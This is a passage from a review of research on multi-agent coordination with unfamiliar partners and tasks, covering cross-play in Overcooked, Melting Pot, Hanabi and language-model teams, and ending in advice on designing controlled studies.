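Research on new tasks has largely been separate from research on new partners. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, describe one line of work that gives a team new tasks but ignores unfamiliar teammates, and another, ad hoc teamwork, that gives an agent unfamiliar teammates but usually keeps the task fixed. Hu and colleagues add that papers often leave unclear whether the agents could train further on the new situation, which the term "zero-shot" rules out.

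Researchers usually use PettingZoo to train agents on one task, then score the same agents together on that task. This reveals very little about how the agents cope with new partners, layouts or tasks. If the task draws its starting positions at random, as Simple Spread does, the score covers new starting states of the kind the agents trained on, but not new partners or a new game. The program-generated environments that Terry and colleagues hoped to add could also test new layouts.

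### Two levers and ten training runs

Two agents each pull one of two levers and earn 10 points only if they pull the same one. Suppose researchers train ten pairs with different seeds, and five pairs settle on the left lever and five on the right. Every pair earns 10 points in self-play, where each agent plays with the partner it trained with.

In cross-play, agents from different runs play together. A "left" agent has nine new partners, four of which also pull left, so its average score is 40/9, or about 4.4. The gap of 5.6 points between self-play and cross-play measures how much the agents relied on their own convention. This reliance could not be seen in the training scores, since all ten were perfect.

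Research on zero-shot coordination looks for ways to train agents separately so that they can cooperate when they first meet. This can require giving up some self-play score. If a third lever gave 9 points when both agents pulled it, ordinary training would still usually settle on one of the 10-point levers. But agents that can't agree on a lever beforehand would do better to pull the third. Each can expect its partner to reason the same way, so they would be sure of 9 points, while picking at random between the other two would give 5 on average. The Other-Play training method uses this idea. The designer specifies which parts of the game are interchangeable, and the method discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices between them.

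### How much strangers cost in Overcooked

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, measured the gap in the five standard Overcooked kitchens. They trained ten agents per kitchen with PPO and paired each with all the others. They then repeated the experiment with more varied starting states:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
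|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

With ordinary training, pairing agents that had not trained together did not lower the average score in two kitchens, but cut it by more than half in two others. Results varied widely between pairs. In Counter Circuit, some of these pairs did as well as partners that had trained together, and others failed completely.

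A gap like this can have two causes. The agents may have incompatible conventions, as with the levers, or a new partner may lead an agent into situations it has never seen. Gessler and colleagues illustrate the second cause with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a bulb. Bob can tell which animal it was by whether the bulb's number is odd or even. The players need no convention, because every button gives Bob the answer. But Bob fails with a new Alice if he has only seen the bulbs that his old partner's button lights. A Bob trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with everyone.

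Gessler and colleagues used the varied starts to test whether the same thing happens in Overcooked. At intervals during training, they had all pairings of the ten agents play together and saved every tenth state. Each agent still trained only with itself, but started its episodes from these saved states. The gap almost disappeared in Forced Coordination and shrank considerably in the two ring-shaped kitchens. The team concluded that Overcooked gives a misleading picture of coordination with strangers, because a method can raise its cross-play score just by showing agents more situations.

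The evidence for this is strong in Forced Coordination and weaker in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where agents still scored about a quarter lower with unfamiliar partners. Some of the remaining gap may come from real conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that some separately trained agents in Coordination Ring preferred to walk clockwise and others anticlockwise. The experiment helps to explain the gap, but it does not show that the agents could cope with any unfamiliar partner, because the saved states came from the same ten agents that later served as test partners.

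### What OvercookedV2 changed

All five standard kitchens allow only one recipe, so a cook never has to work out what its partner is making. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) notes that this leaves cooks uncertain only about where their partner will go. In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues added several ingredients and a randomly drawn recipe. Cooks see only the area around them, so they must be near a sign to read the recipe. Designers can also randomise starting positions and add a button that shows the recipe for a few steps, with a penalty for using it.

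The new layouts come in three types, each with a simple and a more complex version:

- In **Grounded Coordination**, only one cook can see the recipe. It can pay to press the button, which any partner will understand, or invent a free signal, such as putting an onion on a certain counter, which only its training partner will understand.
- In **Test-Time Protocol Formation**, there is no button. The cooks learn whether a delivery was right, and have to use this feedback to agree on signals while they play.
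- In **Demo Cook**, there is neither a button nor feedback, so a cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot.

Gessler and colleagues tested four methods with ten seeds each: ordinary self-play, self-play with varied starts, Other-Play, and fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a collection of other agents and their earlier versions. Agents from all four did badly with partners they had not trained with. The researchers concluded that the field needed fundamentally new methods that can adapt to a partner during play.

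In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got much better results with existing language models. They gave a model the rules of a layout, a place to run code and two hours, and asked it to write a program that would play well with unknown partners. The model could test its programs only against themselves, and had no access to the internet or the simulator's source code. The finished program played without the model's help. Each model did this six times from a fresh start, with differently worded instructions.

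In the table, the first number in each pair is the self-play score and the second the cross-play score:

| Layout | Ordinary self-play training | Best cross-play of the four 2025 methods | GPT-6 Astra's programs | Claude Fable 5.1's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 6 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
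| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 6 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |

In most layouts, the programs scored nearly as well with unfamiliar partners as with copies of themselves. Six programs written by one model might work together only because they share its habits. But programs written by different models also worked together, and on every layout they scored higher than the best earlier method had with unfamiliar partners. Memorised solutions don't seem to explain the results either. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, and the approach also worked on two layouts that Chirra and colleagues had just designed. The models may still share general ideas about how people cook or cooperate,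 and the team did not try to measure how much that helped.

The instructions also affected the results. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores and a larger gap.

### Strangers from a different method

Cross-play usually pairs agents that one method produced with different seeds. Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi results show that this can reveal little about how agents play with other partners. They also tested agents with bots trained on records of human games and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions popular with human players. Scores are out of 25.

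| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO, with a bonus for random choices | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, with the conventions described | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| IPPO guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

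The bonus for random choices almost eliminated IPPO's gap between self-play and cross-play. But agents trained with it did slightly worse than plain IPPO when paired with the bots trained on human games, and hardly better when paired with Will-Hanabi. Separate training runs had converged on a way of playing that other partners did not share. Chirra and colleagues therefore treat a high cross-play score as necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with unfamiliar partners.

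The neural network in the last row was trained by self-play, with a second training term that pushed it towards the actions of a program that followed the described conventions. It combined IPPO's skill with conventions that others could understand.

### How Melting Pot tests agents

Melting Pot, a suite from DeepMind, makes unfamiliar partners part of the test. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, set out the procedure:

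1. The **substrate** is the physical world: the map, the objects and the rules. Agents may train in it as long as researchers like.
2. The **background population** is a set of bots that the designers train separately and keep for testing. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, for example, one bot cleans only if others do.
3. The **focal population** consists of the agents under test. For each game, the test draws players from it independently.
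4. A **scenario** combines a substrate with a background population and fixes which players come from which group. Focal agents may be the majority ("resident" mode) or the minority ("visitor" mode).
5. The **score** is the average return of the focal players alone. To compare scenarios, the developers rescale it so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. These are often an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter" that trained on the scenario itself. If they earn 10 and 110, a focal population that earns 60 scores 0.5.

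One scenario takes place in Allelopathic Harvest, where 16 players plant and eat berries. Berries ripen faster the more there are of their colour, and each player gets 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Four focal players who prefer red join twelve bots that mostly plant green. The four can't turn the field red, so they have to notice that the others are planting green and do the same.

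The test draws focal players independently, which penalises teams with a fixed division of labour. If one agent has learned only to clean and another only to harvest, a game may end up with two harvesters. Leibo and colleagues chose this deliberately, to favour agents that can take on whatever role is needed.

The 2021 version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

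### High training scores, low test scores

Leibo and colleagues trained three methods on every substrate, each in a selfish version and, except in purely competitive games, a "prosocial" version whose agents share their rewards. In Stag Hunt and a similar coordination game, two of the prosocial methods did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored closer to random in the test scenarios. Their agents had only met cooperative partners in training, and an agent that always hunts the stag earns nothing when its partner hunts hares. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

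Agents can score low with unfamiliar partners for reasons other than a failure to adapt. In the 2021 Melting Pot tests, none of the methods learned the cooking substrates even with their training partners, so the agents had no skill to carry over. In one cooking scenario of Melting Pot 2.0, the random agent beat every trained one because it stayed out of the way of competent bots.

The rescaled scores can also make agents look better than they are. In the game Coins, the random agent loses so many points that all the trained agents appear to do well, though none had learned to cooperate. The ranking of methods also changed between 2021 and 2022. V-MPO came first in 2021 and the simplest method, an actor-critic baseline, came last, but the baseline came first the next year. Agapiou and colleagues think this was mainly because they had given the baseline a component that V-MPO already had,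 which keeps rewards of different sizes on a common scale. They had also added scenarios and changed the computing setup.

One remedy is to vary the partners during training. In *RPM*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) saved policies throughout training and sorted them by how much reward they earned. At the start of some episodes, they replaced the current agents with a random selection of saved ones, so agents met partners of very different skill. They report average improvements of up to 402% in Melting Pot's test scenarios. A percentage like this can be large because the starting score was low, so it doesn't show how well the agents played.

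### Training in many kitchens

Another approach is to vary the layout during training instead of the partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) call this cross-environment cooperation (CEC) in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ Overcooked kitchens, and trained agents in self-play on kitchens it generated for 3 billion steps. For comparison, they trained other methods separately on each of the five standard kitchens for the same number of steps.

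Jha and colleagues paired agents trained from different random seeds and tested them in the five standard kitchens, which CEC had not trained on, and in 100 newly generated ones. CEC had higher cross-play scores than the specialists, even in the kitchens where the specialists had trained. In the new kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T, a strong method for unfamiliar partners, always scored zero.

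Eighty people also played with the agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. With them, CEC scored higher than fictitious co-play did but lower than E3T, which had trained in those two kitchens. The players still rated CEC as the more adaptable and less frustrating partner, and it bumped into them least often.

The standard kitchens were held out for testing, but CEC's agents had trained on the same floor plans with the stations in different places. The generator starts from the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the stations and cooks at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It rejects a kitchen only if its stations are in the same places as in a test kitchen. It is still unknown whether the agents could cook in a kitchen with unfamiliar walls.

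Gessler and colleagues' experiment also suggests a simple explanation for CEC's success with new partners. If much of the gap in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations, training in many kitchens will reduce it, even if the agents learn nothing about partners. Games that depend more on conventions are a better test, and the results there are mixed.

In one of Jha and colleagues' grid games, two agents must stand on two different goals, so they have to settle who takes which. Agents trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) scored 0.93 with unfamiliar partners on a grid they had not trained on, close to the 0.955 of an ideal partner. When the agents could choose between two pairs of goals, CEC's score fell to 0.40, still above fictitious co-play (0.25) and ordinary self-play (0.08). Zhang and colleagues tested a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. CEC handled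 new goal positions, but its score dropped with new partners.

Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both partners and layouts. Their method, CECP, trains several agents separately across many kitchens. A new agent then trains across many kitchens, partnered with early, middle and late versions of six of those agents. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do. In the meeting game with a new partner and new goal positions, CECP scored about twice as high as CEC. It also beat CEC in the five standard Overcooked kitchens and in 100 new ones. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without the prediction task.

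In a further test, 73 people each played one game with each of six methods and earned the most with CECP. However, the comparison left out E3T, which had earned more than CEC with people in Jha and colleagues' study. The benefit of varying both partners and layouts also depends on how it is done. When Jha and colleagues combined CEC with E3T, which makes the training partner act partly at random, the cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28.

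### A different game

CEC and CECP were trained on a single game. Jha and colleagues define their tasks as sharing the same rules and reward and differing only in how they start. The results are evidence about new layouts and partners, but they don't show that learning to cooperate in kitchens helps an agent in football or Hanabi.

The agents could not attempt those games without changes. CEC's network reads a 9-by-9 grid with 26 numbers per cell, and has no input for a hand of cards. Leibo and colleagues note that a policy can't move between Melting Pot's substrates either, because observations and actions can differ, and they trained new agents for each one. A high average over 50 substrates therefore shows that a training method works in many games, not that any single agent can play many games.

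Chirra and colleagues used one procedure to have coding agents write programs for OvercookedV2, Hanabi and another card game, Yokai. The programs cooperated well with unfamiliar partners in all three games. But the model read the rules and wrote a new program for each game, so these results don't show that a single program can transfer between games.

Even within Overcooked, specialising in one kitchen can make an agent worse in others. When Jha and colleagues trained CEC agents for another 100 million steps in a single standard kitchen, the agents got higher cross-play scores there but did worse in the 100 new kitchens.

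## Do these environments tell us about teams of language-model agents?

Many multi-agent systems now consist of language models that never trained in the environment where researchers test them. A model that plays Overcooked reads a description of the kitchen and picks actions using what it learned elsewhere, and its weights do not change during play. Researchers can still use games to see how such a team fails, but its scores are not directly comparable to those of trained agents, because the models may already know the game and can talk to each other in plain language.

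### No shared training

Language models that weren't trained together have to get their conventions from general knowledge, the game's description or messages during play. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works in nine simple games.

In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without penalty, but the two have never agreed what it means. She can instead give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. If strangers read the light the same way only half the time, signalling earns 0 on average, so removing the wall is better. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each model's reasoning treated its own interpretation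 as the usual one.

Several models also changed their choices when the game was reworded, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, and in another test translated the whole description into German. A network trained from scratch receives numbers instead of these names. For a language model, the description is part of the task, so two studies can use the same game and still set different tasks.

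A model may fail to coordinate with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but in only about 5% when told that its partner was an identical copy. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports more favourable results for copies playing one-shot games without messages. Many models earned more than the Nash baseline, the score expected at a game-theoretic equilibrium, in most types of two-player game, but most earned less in team games with three actions per player.

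Such results can become outdated within months. Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play the games, and these programs coordinated even worse than models that chose each action themselves. Chirra and colleagues later had newer models write programs, which cooperated well with unfamiliar partners in much harder games. The newer models could also test and revise their programs, whereas the earlier ones wrote theirs in one go. Chirra and colleagues found that both revision and a more capable model helped.

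### Games the model already knows

A language model has probably read a great deal about chess, one of PettingZoo's Classic games. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tests models on positions that resemble their training data and on positions that do not. Recent models proposed illegal moves in more than half of the unfamiliar positions, but in at most 2.2% of the familiar ones. Game Arena, a platform where language models compete at games, now starts some chess matches from preset openings because, according to *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), models kept falling back on a few memorised lines.

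Language models can also recall some facts about the cooperative benchmarks. Chirra and colleagues asked four models questions about OvercookedV2 and Hanabi. Both Claude models could name all six standard OvercookedV2 layouts, but none of the four models could reconstruct one exactly. On Hanabi, the models earned 83–89% of the points for recalling a set of conventions popular with human players, but applied them correctly in only 42–75% of the worked examples.

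A pair of language models may remember Hanabi signals that a pair trained from scratch has to invent, so the two pairs' scores may measure different abilities. Recall is still a legitimate part of playing Hanabi well, since human players also learn conventions from others.

Hanabi scores also depend on how researchers present the game. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games for each team size. The best models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, while experienced human players score about 18 to 23. In one five-player game, Grok 3 Mini averaged 12.2 with a minimal prompt and 16.1 with a prompt that listed what each card could be and asked for probabilities. Similarly detailed prompts lowered the scores of all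 but one of the models that do not reason at length before answering.

In Hanabi, Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points when they ran out of lives, while Chirra and colleagues gave such teams zero, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### Rankings that change with the game

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VS-Bench*, tested 15 models that can read images on ten games. These included Hanabi, Overcooked, PettingZoo's Knights Archers Zombies and a competitive MPE task. On their scale, an agent that acts at random scores 0 and a strong reference agent scores 100. The four best models overall scored:

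| Model | Hanabi | Overcooked | Knights Archers Zombies | MPE | Average of ten games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 55.8 | 15.6 | 29.5 | 37.2 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.4 | 38.9 | 23.2 |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 56.7 | 10.1 | 14.1 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.7 | 10.1 | 5.3 | 39.4 | 18.1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last of the four in Hanabi and first, by a small margin, in MPE. The 26 people who played the same games averaged 62.7. The models did only slightly better when Xu and colleagues replaced the images with text in three of the games, so reading the images was not the main problem.

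*Collab-Overcooked* (2025) has six levels of difficulty, and GPT-4o's success rate fell from 94% on the first to 4% on the last. The higher levels require both more steps and more cooperation, so these scores do not show how much of the fall came from cooperation.

### ALEM: more cooperation in the same world

ALEM, released in June 2026, lets researchers raise the need for cooperation without changing the game world. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues built it on Craftax-Coop, a survival game in which agents gather resources, make tools and fight monsters (*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, 2026). A warrior, a forager and a miner explore nine levels for up to 10,000 steps.

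The agents depend on each other over different stretches of time:

- **Long-range:** one agent gathers wood for a pickaxe, which lets another mine stone much later.
- **Handover:** one agent starts a job, such as mining a block, and another has to finish it within a few steps.
- **Synchronous:** two or three agents act on the same target at the same step. In the "hard" version a lone agent gets nothing, and in the "soft" version it can still earn a smaller reward.

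Each episode has a new map. The program also randomly chooses which blocks, monsters and building sites require cooperation, what type of cooperation they require, and how many agents must take part. Agents therefore cannot memorise, for example, that iron always requires two agents.

Specialisation is soft, meaning that any agent may try any job. A specialist always succeeds, while the others succeed with probability 1 − α. The number α also controls several other settings:

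| Setting | Easy (α = 0.3) | Medium (α = 0.6) | Hard (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a non-specialist succeeds | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that a lone attempt at a soft task fails | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Steps allowed for a handover | 9–17 | 5–10 | 3–6 |

Tasks that need all three agents also become more common as α rises, but the map and the number of opportunities to cooperate stay the same.

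### Scores and failures in ALEM

Tessera and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11 open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Each team was three copies of one model. At every step, each copy received a text description of what it could see, and could send a message and write private notes. For comparison, the researchers trained agents with four MARL methods, wrote a scripted policy that could see the whole world, and played one session on Easy and one on Hard themselves.

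The scores are percentages of the maximum reward. Base tasks are the ordinary survival goals:

| Team | Base tasks, Hard | Coordination tasks, Hard | Total, Hard | Total, Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Best MARL method, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 | 21.4 |
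| Scripted policy | 7.3 | 17.0 | 11.4 | 31.1 |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 | 26.6 |

GPT-5.4 came second among the language models on base tasks but did worse on coordination than several much smaller models, which shows why the separate scores matter. Its agents traded resources more often than any other team's but seldom revived fallen teammates.

Acting at the same moment was especially hard. Gemini earned 18% of the available reward on hard synchronous tasks, and the next-best models earned 9%. Almost all the agents did poorly on building projects, which require a long chain of preparation before the joint action. Gemini earned 7% of the reward for these, no other language model earned more than 2%, and the trained agents earned nothing.

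Removing messages lowered Gemini's coordination score on Hard from 17.5 to 5.3 and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8 to 3.8, but changed their base scores much less. Gemini's messages dealt with timing more often than Gemma's. Gemini also used its notes to plan future turns, while Gemma mostly recorded the current situation. Removing the notes lowered only Gemini's coordination score.

Mixing models made coordination worse. Each of the six mixed teams tested scored lower on coordination than the average its three models earned in single-model teams. The mean drop was 3.3 percentage points, though most mixed teams did slightly better on base tasks.

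The language models' average total was about 6% at every difficulty. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most models coordinate too unreliably for α to affect their scores. For those models, a steady score is not evidence that they cope well with harder cooperation.

### Did dependence between agents cause the difficulty?

Low scores could simply mean that the models are bad at survival games. To check this, Tessera and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B on four versions of the game with the same underlying world and compared only the base scores. Gemma scored 12.8 as a single agent, 11.4 in a team, 10.1 in a team with specialised roles and 7.3 in the full game on Hard. The score fell 43% from the first version to the last, but neighbouring results are too close to tell apart and the test used only one model.

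Another of their experiments suggests why the last step lowered the score. On Hard, Gemma was given the rules of the basic game but no explanation of the cooperative tasks. Its base score was 10.1, the same as in the version without those tasks, and its coordination score was 0.7. When the researchers explained the tasks and marked them during play, coordination rose to 8.8 and the base score fell to 7.3. Part of the 43% drop may therefore come from agents spending time on cooperative tasks that the base score doesn't count.

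Models may recall Craftax's recipes from their training data, which could help with base tasks. But in the same experiment, Gemma scored almost nothing on coordination with only the rules of the basic game.

The researchers also tested trained agents in the four versions with the information-theoretic diagnostics from the audit of 37 tasks, which Tessera also led. All the measures of dependence between agents rose as the versions added a team, roles and cooperative tasks. This supports the design, but the measures can be positive even when agents don't really need a teammate's information, and they describe trained networks, not language models.

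Raising α also affects more than joint tasks. The scripted policy's base score fell from 27.1 on Easy to 7.3 on Hard, probably in part because an agent without the right specialist fails nine times out of ten on Hard. α measures how much worse a team does when its agents do not divide up the work and act together, but it cannot separate the effect of poor division of work from the effect of not acting together.

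### From games to shared work

ALEM's test design carries over well to other work. Researchers can give the same tasks to one agent and to several, change one demand while keeping the world fixed, and remove messages to see what they contributed. Melting Pot's method of placing agents among unfamiliar bots also works for language models.

Two benchmarks compare one agent with several on software development. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, a rate around 50% lower than that of one agent that built both features. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gives agents separate requests for the same code. When the requests contradicted each other, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that saw all of them succeeded 62% of the time, while agents running the same model in parallel succeeded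 16% of the time.

The results carry over less well. Messages accounted for more than half of the coordination score in ALEM, but a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss in the shared-code tasks. One possible reason is that ALEM gives agents the exact requirements of each joint task, so they only have to agree on who acts and when. Coding agents first have to notice that their requests conflict.

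Rankings of trained agents are an even weaker guide. A ranking of QMIX above MAPPO compares two training procedures, and a language model that has not trained in the game uses neither. Language models can also respond differently to new partners than trained agents do. Separately trained Hanabi agents often fail when they play together, but when Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok 3 Mini in a team with copies of o4-mini, the mixed team scored between the averages for all-Grok teams (14.9) and all-o4-mini teams (11.3). They tested only one pair of models, though, and ALEM's mixed teams did lose coordination.

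Some evidence suggests that cooperative skill can transfer between games. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on rated Hanabi moves, then tested it in a game where ten agents have to choose numbers that add up to a hidden target without seeing each other's guesses. Its teams won 73% and 71.5% of games in two rounds of tests, compared with 61% and 60.5% before training. But both games are small, with fixed rules, and neither resembles office work.

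Whether game results carry over to shared software or office work depends on how closely the demands match. ALEM's handovers resemble one developer finishing what another began, but ALEM also requires teammates to act at the same instant, which developers seldom have to do. It never gives teammates contradictory instructions, so its scores don't measure how well a team handles the conflicting requests that caused so much trouble in the shared-code tasks.

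## How can a study be designed to support a broader claim?

Suppose a team wants to claim that its method A coordinates better than method B under partial observability. A higher average return on ten tasks is not enough evidence, because the hidden information may not matter on those tasks, or A may learn faster on every kind of task. The team can answer most such objections if it plans for them before the first training run.

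### Saying what the claim covers

The claim that method A beats method B "under partial observability" is too vague to test. Agents in SMAC see only part of the battlefield, yet on several maps they can win without observations. A testable version would be that teams trained with A earn more reward than teams trained with B for the same number of steps, because A's agents make better use of what their teammates know. The claim would cover cooperative tasks for two to ten agents in which one agent sees something that a teammate needs but can neither see nor infer.

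This wording limits the claim to partners that trained together. It also gives a reason for A's lead, which the team can test separately from the lead.

The researchers then list the properties of the tasks. The defining property is that a teammate holds information an agent needs. The claim should also hold for different team sizes, for frequent and rare rewards, and for agents that can send messages as well as those that can only watch each other move, so the tasks have to vary in these respects. Starting states should be random, since agents could otherwise memorise their moves.

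### Choosing tasks in pairs

The most useful comparison for a task with the defining property is a copy that lacks it and is otherwise identical.

| Environment | What only a teammate knows | Matched version |
|---|---|---|
| SMACv2, extended challenge | where an enemy is, if the teammate saw it first | all soldiers see all enemies in range |
| OvercookedV2, Grounded Coordination | the recipe | both cooks see the recipe |
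| Simple Reference | which landmark is the agent's target | each agent sees its own target |
| Level-Based Foraging with short sight | where a distant item is | all robots see the whole grid |

The team would have to write some of the matched versions, but this only takes a change to what the agents observe.

Suppose method A averages 0.70 and method B 0.50 on the versions with hidden information. If A scores 0.90 and B 0.72 on the matched versions without it, A leads by 0.20 with hidden information and 0.18 without. Only 0.02 of its lead is specific to hidden information, so A is a better learner in general, and the claim that it handles hidden information better fails. If B instead scores 0.88 on the matched versions, A leads by only 0.02 there, so 0.18 of its lead is specific to hidden information and the claim survives. The matched versions must not be so easy that both methods get full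 marks, because A then cannot show a general advantage and the lead specific to hidden information looks larger than it is.

The team also needs to tune on different tasks from the ones it tests on. Gorsane and colleagues cite a 2011 proposal to tune methods on one sample of environments and test them on another from the same range, which guards against overfitting to particular environments.

### Fixing the list and the verdict

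A team that picks its tasks after seeing results can make one method look better than another through selection alone, as the six-map analysis of SMAC showed. The team should therefore publish a dated list of tasks before running the experiments and state which results would refute its claim.

In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to a game in which two predators chase two prey on a small grid. They compared IQL with a central version that learns a value for each joint action. Before measuring coordination, they recorded twelve time-stamped predictions. A difference counted only if it went the same way in at least eight of ten seeds, passed a significance test and reached a minimum size, such as 5 percentage points for a share. They used a script to apply these criteria. Of the eleven predictions they reported,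 three were supported and five refuted. For example, they expected predators to coordinate more when the prey were faster, but found the opposite. They left out the twelfth because it concerned an earlier training budget.

The minimum size matters because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant with enough data, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They advise against significance tests and prefer intervals that show how large the difference could be.

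The team might require method A to show an extra lead of at least 0.05, with a 95% interval entirely above zero and the same direction in at least three of the four environments. The claim is refuted if B meets the same standard, and undecided if neither does. The team should also state in advance that the claim fails if A's lead disappears once B gets the same tuning effort.

### Control runs

A control run changes one thing about the agents or their partners to show what a score depends on.

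| Control run | If the score hardly changes | If the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| No observations, or only the time step | a fixed routine is enough for this task | agents need their observations, though perhaps not each other's |
| No memory | the current observation is enough, or the method did not learn to use the past | the past matters, perhaps only for counting steps |
| One shared network instead of separate ones | separate networks are not needed, though agents may still behave differently | separate networks help, so A and B need the same arrangement |
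| Unfamiliar partners | agents do not depend on a private convention | agents rely on a convention, or the new partner leads them into situations they have never seen |

The scores need a baseline, which agents that act at random can provide. If random agents score 10, blind agents 30 and normal agents 60, the blind agents have achieved (30 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 40%, of the normal agents' improvement over random agents. The team might decide in advance to exclude any task on which blind agents reach 80%. It should screen the tasks with a standard method such as IPPO before it runs A and B, so that the choice of tasks can't depend on which of the two wins.

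The test without memory is the hardest to interpret. If A's agents do equally well without memory on a task meant to require it, the result is as ambiguous as IPPO's in Hanabi. The team can conclude only that its results on this task are not evidence that A uses memory well.

The claim covers only teams that trained together, so results with unfamiliar partners would not refute it. But if A's lead vanished with new partners, the researchers could not shorten the claim to "A coordinates better". They should also test with partners trained by a different method, since separate runs of one method can converge on the same habits.

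### Measuring coordination as well as return

Even with all these controls, the return measures how well a team did, not how its members worked together. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, studied this coordination in a simple environment where agents choose jobs at different places. If two agents choose the same job, the closer one keeps it and the other loses its turn. The researchers counted these clashes, the lost turns and the number of different jobs under way. Teams with nearly the same return could differ substantially on these counts, and a penalty for clashes changed the agents' behaviour with little effect on the return from completing jobs. The researchers warn against relying on any one count alone, because agents that do nothing never clash.

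In the kitchen tasks, the team could count how often the cook who can't see the recipe fetches the right ingredient first. If A's cooks earn more reward but do no better on this measure, the stated reason for A's lead is probably wrong.

Atif and colleagues measured whether a pair of predators achieves more than its members do separately. They calculated how many more prey per step the pair caught than two random predators, then subtracted the same gain for each member hunting with a random partner. For example, if two random predators catch 0.10 prey per step, predator 1 with a random partner 0.16, predator 2 with a random partner 0.15, and the trained pair 0.25, then the pair's gain is 0.15. The members' separate gains are 0.06 and 0.05, which leaves 0.04 from hunting together. On the 5-by-5 grid, trained predators were both near the prey at a capture more often than random ones in 20 of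 24 comparisons, but the pair's gain exceeded the sum of its members' gains in only two. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce the same pattern.

### The 2022 protocol

Gorsane and colleagues followed their survey of 75 papers with a standard procedure for comparing methods on cooperative tasks. Its defaults are:

| Part of the study | Recommendation |
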